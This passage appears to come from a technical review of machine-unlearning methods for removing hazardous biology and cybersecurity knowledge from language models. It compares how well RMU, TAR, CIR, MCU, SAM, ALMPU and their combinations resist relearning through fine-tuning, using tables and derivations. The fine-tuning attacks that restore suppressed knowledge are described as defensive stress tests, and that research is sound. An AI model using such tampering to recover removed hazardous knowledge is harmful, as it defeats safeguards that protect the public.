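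The evidence that UNDO works on hazardous knowledge is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B with $\alpha = 0.25$ and no noise, and tested the result against seven kinds of relearning. UNDO slowed relearning of both biology and cybersecurity but lowered MMLU by 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between resisting relearning and preserving MMLU. Lee and colleagues suspect that the distilled model needed more training, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original model saw in pretraining. A company that already distils its large models into cheaper ones could apply unlearning to the large model first at little extra cost.

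### The case for unlearning finished models

Defenders of unlearning can point to existing models and to hazards that a developer discovers only after training, since filtering would then mean repeating pretraining. RMU takes a few hundred updates and CIR takes seconds per fact, whereas the filter in *Deep Ignorance* adds little compute only if the developer was going to train a new model anyway.

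Lee and colleagues also consider it impractical to audit and filter training data accurately at the scale large models need. O'Brien and colleagues weaken this objection by showing that a simple filter can work on 550 billion tokens, but they filtered one field of biology and had an expert-made forget set to guide them. The knowledge behind cyberattacks may be harder to separate from ordinary programming. If a filter misses hazardous documents, the developer can still use unlearning to suppress what the model learned from them.

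These are good reasons to use unlearning in a model that stays on the company's own servers, but much weaker reasons to release an unlearned model's weights. For an existing model, UNDO is currently the most plausible way to remove knowledge durably. However, its best results require repeating more than half of the original training, and no one has shown similar results for hazardous knowledge in a large model.

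## Whether weight and activation methods can be combined

UNDO's best results require repeating more than half of the original training, so it would help if methods that need less compute and work on existing models could be combined to offset each other's weaknesses. When Che and colleagues tampered with their unlearned models, the model treated with TAR kept the most biology knowledge suppressed but could barely hold a conversation. The model treated with rerouting conversed well but regained most of the knowledge. A model treated with both kinds of method might resist tampering and still converse well, or it might suffer the damage that each method causes.

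A developer can combine them in at least four ways:

- An activation loss decides what to disrupt, and a weight-space rule shapes the updates that do it.
- One method produces a starting point, and the other goes on training from there.
- Both methods contribute terms to one objective, and the model trains on them together.
- The developer finishes one method, then applies the other to the result as a separate edit.

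### An activation loss with filtered updates

MLP breaking with CIR already combines the two kinds of method. Its loss is computed on activations, and CIR removes shared directions from the weight update that the loss produces. Xiao and colleagues also tried adding MCU, which removes large directions from the loss, and SAM, which trains against a worst-case change to the weights. They tested these additions with both RMU and MLP breaking on Llama-3.1-8B, using WMDP questions and Years, a set of questions about the dates of twentieth-century events.

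The table gives accuracy on a held-out fifth of the facts after fine-tuning on the rest. The last column gives the lowest and highest MMLU scores across the three sets, measured before fine-tuning.

| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Years | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| RMU | 54.6% | 49.8% | 64.3% | 45.5–56.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 53.9% | 48.7% | 54.9% | 46.5–52.0% |
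| RMU + SAM | 53.5% | 49.0% | 65.6% | 51.9–54.9% |
| RMU + CIR | 50.5% | 47.6% | 37.4% | 57.1–64.1% |
| RMU + CIR + SAM | 49.2% | 33.0% | 36.6% | 57.1–64.4% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 43.3% | 39.5% | 33.7% | 57.2–64.7% |
| MLP breaking | 55.8% | 58.8% | 51.5% | 58.7–61.8% |
| MLP breaking + MCU | 52.0% | 57.5% | 49.5% | 60.3–61.5% |
| MLP breaking + SAM | 47.4% | 48.5% | 47.4% | 57.5–58.0% |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 37.2% | 29.7% | 39.4% | 64.6–65.0% |
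| MLP breaking + CIR + SAM | 28.5% | 31.4% | 36.9% | 64.3–65.3% |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 31.6% | 26.4% | 30.9% | 63.8–64.7% |

CIR lowered accuracy after fine-tuning in all six comparisons, and adding MCU to CIR lowered it by another three to nine points each time. Without CIR, MCU gained less than four points in five of the six. The exception was RMU on Years, where accuracy fell by more than nine points, but MMLU also fell by nearly five. (MLP breaking with SAM has identical figures for cybersecurity and Years in every column of the paper's full results, so one set may be a copying error.)

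We can check whether CIR and MCU help each other by comparing their joint effect with the sum of their separate effects. If $R$ is accuracy after fine-tuning, the extra gain from using both is

$$R_{\mathrm{CIR}} + R_{\mathrm{MCU}} - R_{\text{neither}} - R_{\text{both}}$$

For RMU on cybersecurity, this is $50.5 + 53.9 - 54.6 - 43.3 = 6.5$ points. It is positive in five of the six cases, ranging from about 2 to 7 points. In the sixth, RMU on Years, it is $-5.7$, perhaps because the combination had already brought accuracy down to 33.7%, which left little room for it to fall further.

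Xiao and colleagues did not hold these runs to the same limit on damage to performance on ordinary text, though. Runs without CIR raised the loss on Wikipedia text by 10 to 36%, while most runs with CIR raised it by 1% or less. The methods also started the fine-tuning at different accuracies. A separate comparison for MLP breaking with CIR largely avoids these differences by choosing versions with nearly equal accuracy before fine-tuning and similar Wikipedia loss. Adding MCU still lowered accuracy after fine-tuning, from 38.9% to 32.6% on cybersecurity and from 29.6% to 25.4% on biology. The version with MCU needed 208 steps instead of 96 to forget as much about cybersecurity, and 231 instead of 154 for biology.

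The benefit also appeared on two other models, Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B, where MCU lowered accuracy after fine-tuning on the WMDP questions by five to nine points. The benefit can disappear with a poor setting. When MCU removed only two directions for biology instead of eight, accuracy after fine-tuning was 36.7%, worse than with CIR alone. The search for the number of directions took accuracy after fine-tuning into account, so the final results may look somewhat better than a developer could expect on new facts.

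Xiao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to reproduce the original model's activations, which might be expected to work well against a method built on an activation loss. Cybersecurity accuracy rose from 25% to 59% for gradient ascent and from 19% to 36% for MLP breaking with CIR, but only from 26% to 29% when they added MCU. This test requires the original model, which already has the knowledge, so it is more useful as a check on how thoroughly the combination changed the network than as a realistic threat.

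### An unlearned model as the starting point

TAR begins with an activation-space step, which trains the model to send hazardous tokens towards fixed random vectors. Only then does it rehearse fine-tuning. The corrected results from Tamirisa and colleagues include each phase on its own, for the biology version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Training | MMLU | WMDP before fine-tuning | WMDP after fine-tuning |
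|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Activation step only | 59.7% | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| Rehearsal only | 62.5% | 47.3% | 35.5% |
| Both | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Both, with a quarter of the weight on resisting attacks | 62.5% | 29.3% | 39.9% |

These figures support the paper's claim that the rehearsal phase is critical to TAR's resistance, but not its claim that the activation phase is too. Leaving out the activation phase made almost no difference after fine-tuning. That phase does suppress harmful knowledge in the model as released, which would otherwise score 47% on WMDP without any fine-tuning.

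Each phase does part of the unlearning, and their MMLU losses add up almost exactly. The activation step alone lowers MMLU by 7.6 points and the rehearsal alone by 4.8, for a total of 12.4, and the two together lower it by 12.6.

Rehearsal alone and the version in the last row can be compared more fairly because both score 62.5% on MMLU. Including the activation step improves accuracy before fine-tuning by 18 points and worsens it afterwards by about four. That seems worthwhile for most developers, since many people who use an open model never fine-tune it.

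An initial safeguard that does less damage to general performance might be better still. Tamirisa and colleagues say that many existing methods can provide this safeguard, and in the 2024 version of their paper, RMU lowered the same MMLU measure by only 1.5 points. If the losses continued to add up, TAR with RMU as its first phase would keep about 61%. This is only an extrapolation, because the ablation covers one kind of starting point and the 2024 experiments used contaminated data.

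### Training on both at once

SAM and RMU are easy to combine in one objective, because SAM can compute its worst-case weight change from RMU's loss. In results from Xiao and colleagues, adding SAM to plain RMU barely changed accuracy after fine-tuning, which fell by about one point on each WMDP subject and rose by one point on Years.

SAM had a larger effect when CIR was already filtering the updates, but the effect varied. With MLP breaking and CIR, SAM lowered cybersecurity accuracy after fine-tuning from 37.2% to 28.5%, further than MCU did, without lowering MMLU. It slightly raised biology accuracy in the same setup. With RMU and CIR, SAM lowered biology accuracy from 47.6% to 33.0%, but MMLU fell from 63.7% to 57.2%. The paper fairly describes SAM's benefits as inconsistent, though the paper's best cybersecurity result came from using SAM. It includes no run with CIR, MCU and SAM together.

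Invariance regularisation, another possible addition, penalises the slope of the loss on a later task so that training on that task moves the weights less. Fan and colleagues used school mathematics as the later task and found that the method made NPO more durable. They did not combine it with RMU, and SAM's uneven results suggest that a gain with one loss may not carry over to another.

Adding latent adversarial training (LAT) to RMU combines two activation-space methods, and it gave no consistent benefit in the same study. With both, 21% of the model's free-form answers still contained the correct fact, compared with 16% for RMU alone. Fan and colleagues also plotted how the forget loss changes as the weights move. The loss surface was fairly smooth for TAR but irregular for RMU with LAT. They conclude that LAT protects only locally, against changes close to those used in training.

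### ALMPU: a simulated adversary inside the attention heads

ALMPU also combines RMU's loss with an adversary. In *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation* (AAAI 2026), Tian and Zhou direct the adversary at attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens.

ALMPU first looks for the heads that matter most for the hazardous text. It freezes the model and multiplies head $i$ in layer $l$ by adjustable factors:

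$$z^{(l,i)} \leftarrow (1 + A^{(l,i)}) \odot z^{(l,i)}$$

where $z$ is the head's output and $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. Training adjusts the factors to predict the forget set better, with a penalty that keeps most of them near zero. The heads with the largest factors become the targets.

The main phase alternates between two steps. One step updates the model's weights with RMU's forget and retain losses. The other freezes the weights, adds a vector $\delta$ to the output of each chosen head, and trains these vectors to restore the original model's predictions on hazardous text. Training the model against such vectors is intended to make it resist fine-tuning as well.

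Tian and Zhou fine-tuned Zephyr-7B on passages from the biology forget set after unlearning. The original model scores 64.6% on the questions. (The paper reports 100% minus accuracy, converted here.)

| Method | Before | 10 examples | 20 examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 27.9% | 60.8% | 61.7% | 63.6% |
| Gradient ascent with added vectors in all layers | 31.6% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 62.6% |
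| NPO | 30.0% | 53.0% | 60.0% | 64.0% |
| RMU | 29.1% | 48.4% | 61.8% | 63.9% |
| ALMPU | 29.9% | 33.3% | 45.4% | 57.8% |

ALMPU delays relearning, but most of the knowledge returns after only 50 examples. It resisted fine-tuning on Wikipedia no better than RMU did. After 500 examples, the ALMPU and RMU models both still scored about 32%, while the NPO model had risen to 60%. This must have been a mild test, since McKinney and colleagues found that 200 steps on Wikipedia returned an RMU model to its original score. The experiments also didn't measure general ability, so we can't tell how much ALMPU reduced it, if at all.

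ALMPU's adversary changes activations and never simulates fine-tuning, so the method is closer to RMU with LAT than to TAR, although Tian and Zhou describe it as optimising against fine-tuning attacks. The published algorithm computes the weight updates without the added vectors and trains the vectors with the weights fixed. Followed literally, it would produce the same weights as plain RMU, because the vectors could never influence them. Tian and Zhou presumably either kept the vectors on during the weight updates or included them in the finished model, but their description doesn't make clear which.

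In one ablation, Tian and Zhou added adversarial vectors to every head in RMU's layer instead of only the selected ones. Accuracy after fine-tuning on 50 examples was about one point lower, but accuracy before any fine-tuning was 36.1% instead of 29.9%, so the initial unlearning was less effective. They suggest that covering more heads interferes with the initial unlearning.

### One method after another

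Two combinations from the previous section apply their methods separately. Rosati and colleagues added SpecDef to a model that had already unlearned biology with ELM, and O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking to models trained on filtered data. In both, each method addresses a weakness that the other does not. The order is mostly fixed, because data has to be filtered before training, and SpecDef blocks further training of any kind, including unlearning.

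Fan and colleagues tested a combination of two methods that could be applied in either order, though both work on outputs. IDK+AP trains a model to answer "I don't know" to hazardous questions and to answer others normally. It suppressed the hazardous knowledge but greatly damaged the model's general ability. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) only trains the model to prefer a refusal to the hazardous answer. Briefly training with DPO before IDK+AP preserved more general ability, and the unlearning remained effective.

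The likely reason is that IDK+AP trains the model to give one fixed reply a high probability, which is an abrupt change for a model that has never refused these questions. Preference training makes the change more gradual. The test compared IDK+AP with and without this warm start, but did not try the reverse order. Fan and colleagues treat the result as evidence about this pair of methods, not as a general rule.

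### Why combinations can fail

A filter may block the change needed to reduce the loss. Suppose an MLP's original output is $m_0 = (10, 1)$ and a filter prevents updates from changing the first entry. If the new output is $(10, y)$, its dot product with $m_0$ is $100 + y$. The MLP-breaking loss reaches zero only at $y = -100$, so training may push the second entry far past zero, where its original information is already gone. With MCU, the loss excludes the first entry and reaches zero at $y = 0$. This may be one reason why combining CIR and MCU usually gained more than the sum of their separate effects. In practice, earlier matrices in the MLP can still change the first entry, and training stops when the damage reaches its limit, so the real overshoot would be smaller.

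Two methods can also be redundant. CIR and SAM are both meant to produce changes that later training reverses slowly, so where CIR already does this, adding SAM may not help. That would fit the biology results for MLP breaking, but not the cybersecurity results, where SAM helped considerably.

Retain terms can undo earlier forgetting. For example, a method that removes hazardous biology may also change the activations on harmless biology text. If a second method's retain loss compares these activations with the original model's, it will move them back and may restore some of the hazardous knowledge. TAR's second phase avoids this by comparing them with the activations of the model after the first phase. But the retain term then preserves any damage from the first phase, which may be why the damage from TAR's two phases adds up.

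The order can matter because each weight update contains the activations of the moment. After successful RMU training, every hazardous token has an activation close to $cu$. If a developer then applies gradient ascent to a later layer that receives these activations, the update is roughly

$$\Delta W = -\eta\, c \Big(\sum_t g_t\Big) u^\top$$

On the original activation $a'$, this changes the layer's output by an amount proportional to $u \cdot a'$, which is zero if $u$ and $a'$ are at right angles. In that case, fine-tuning that reversed the RMU step would restore the original activations, and the later layer would process them as it did before it was edited. If a developer instead edited the later layer before applying RMU, hazardous text would still produce its original activations during the edit, so the edit would have a better chance of still working after RMU was reversed. This follows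 from the formula, but an experiment would be needed to confirm it because attention and normalisation between the layers could also affect the result.

An activation edit can also make curvature estimates out of date. For a choice between two tokens, the middle factor of the Gauss-Newton matrix is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of one of them. Suppose the model gives the right next word in a harmless text a probability of 0.99, and an activation edit lowers this to 0.90. Then $p(1-p)$ rises from 0.0099 to 0.09, so the prediction is about nine times as sensitive to further changes in the logits. A developer who fitted K-FAC before the edit would underestimate the damage of the next step by the same factor. K-FADE refits its factors before every step, and any method that combines K-FAC with activation edits should refit them after each edit.

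### An experiment with K-FAC and an activation loss

The results for CIR suggest combining K-FAC's scaling with an activation loss, but none of CIR, K-FADE and RepSelect does this. Xiao and colleagues tested activation losses only with CIR, which removes the top directions completely. K-FADE uses K-FAC with an output loss, and RepSelect scales only the largest directions.

The Gauss-Newton derivation does not require an output loss, because progress in forgetting can also be defined as disrupting activations. A developer could put the gradient of an activation loss into K-FADE's update and leave the curvature factors unchanged.

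The choice of activation loss matters, because K-FADE takes only a few large steps. Rerouting would be a poor choice. Its cosine similarity is at its maximum when the activation $h$ equals its original value $h_0$, so its slope there is

$$\frac{h_0}{\|h_0\|^2} - \frac{h_0}{\|h_0\|^2} = 0$$

and the first step would have no direction to follow. MLP breaking uses a dot product instead, whose slope at the starting point is proportional to $m_0$. RMU's loss also has a slope there.

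A fair test would train the same model on the same forget set with each combination of two losses (K-FADE's output loss and MLP breaking) and three kinds of update (plain gradients, CIR and K-FAC). Training should stop at the same level of damage for all six versions, measured for example by the KL divergence on everyday instructions, with MMLU and free-form writing as further checks. Each version should then go through Deeb and Roger's test on held-out facts, at several learning rates and with both full and low-rank fine-tuning.

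The sample would have to be larger than in the existing comparison. With about 40 held-out cybersecurity questions, an accuracy of 35% has a standard error of up to 7.5 points, which is about as large as most of the gains from MCU. If each fifth of the 203 questions were held out in turn, the error would fall to about 3.3 points. This would require five times as much fine-tuning but no additional unlearning.

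If unlearning with MLP breaking lasted equally well with K-FAC and with CIR, while knowledge removed with the output loss returned under every kind of update, K-FADE's weakness would be its loss. If unlearning with the output loss also lasted once CIR filtered its updates, the weakness would more likely be how K-FAC scales the update, for instance by enlarging changes along small directions. If K-FAC with MLP breaking beat all the other combinations at the same level of damage, developers would have good evidence for combining curvature with an activation loss.
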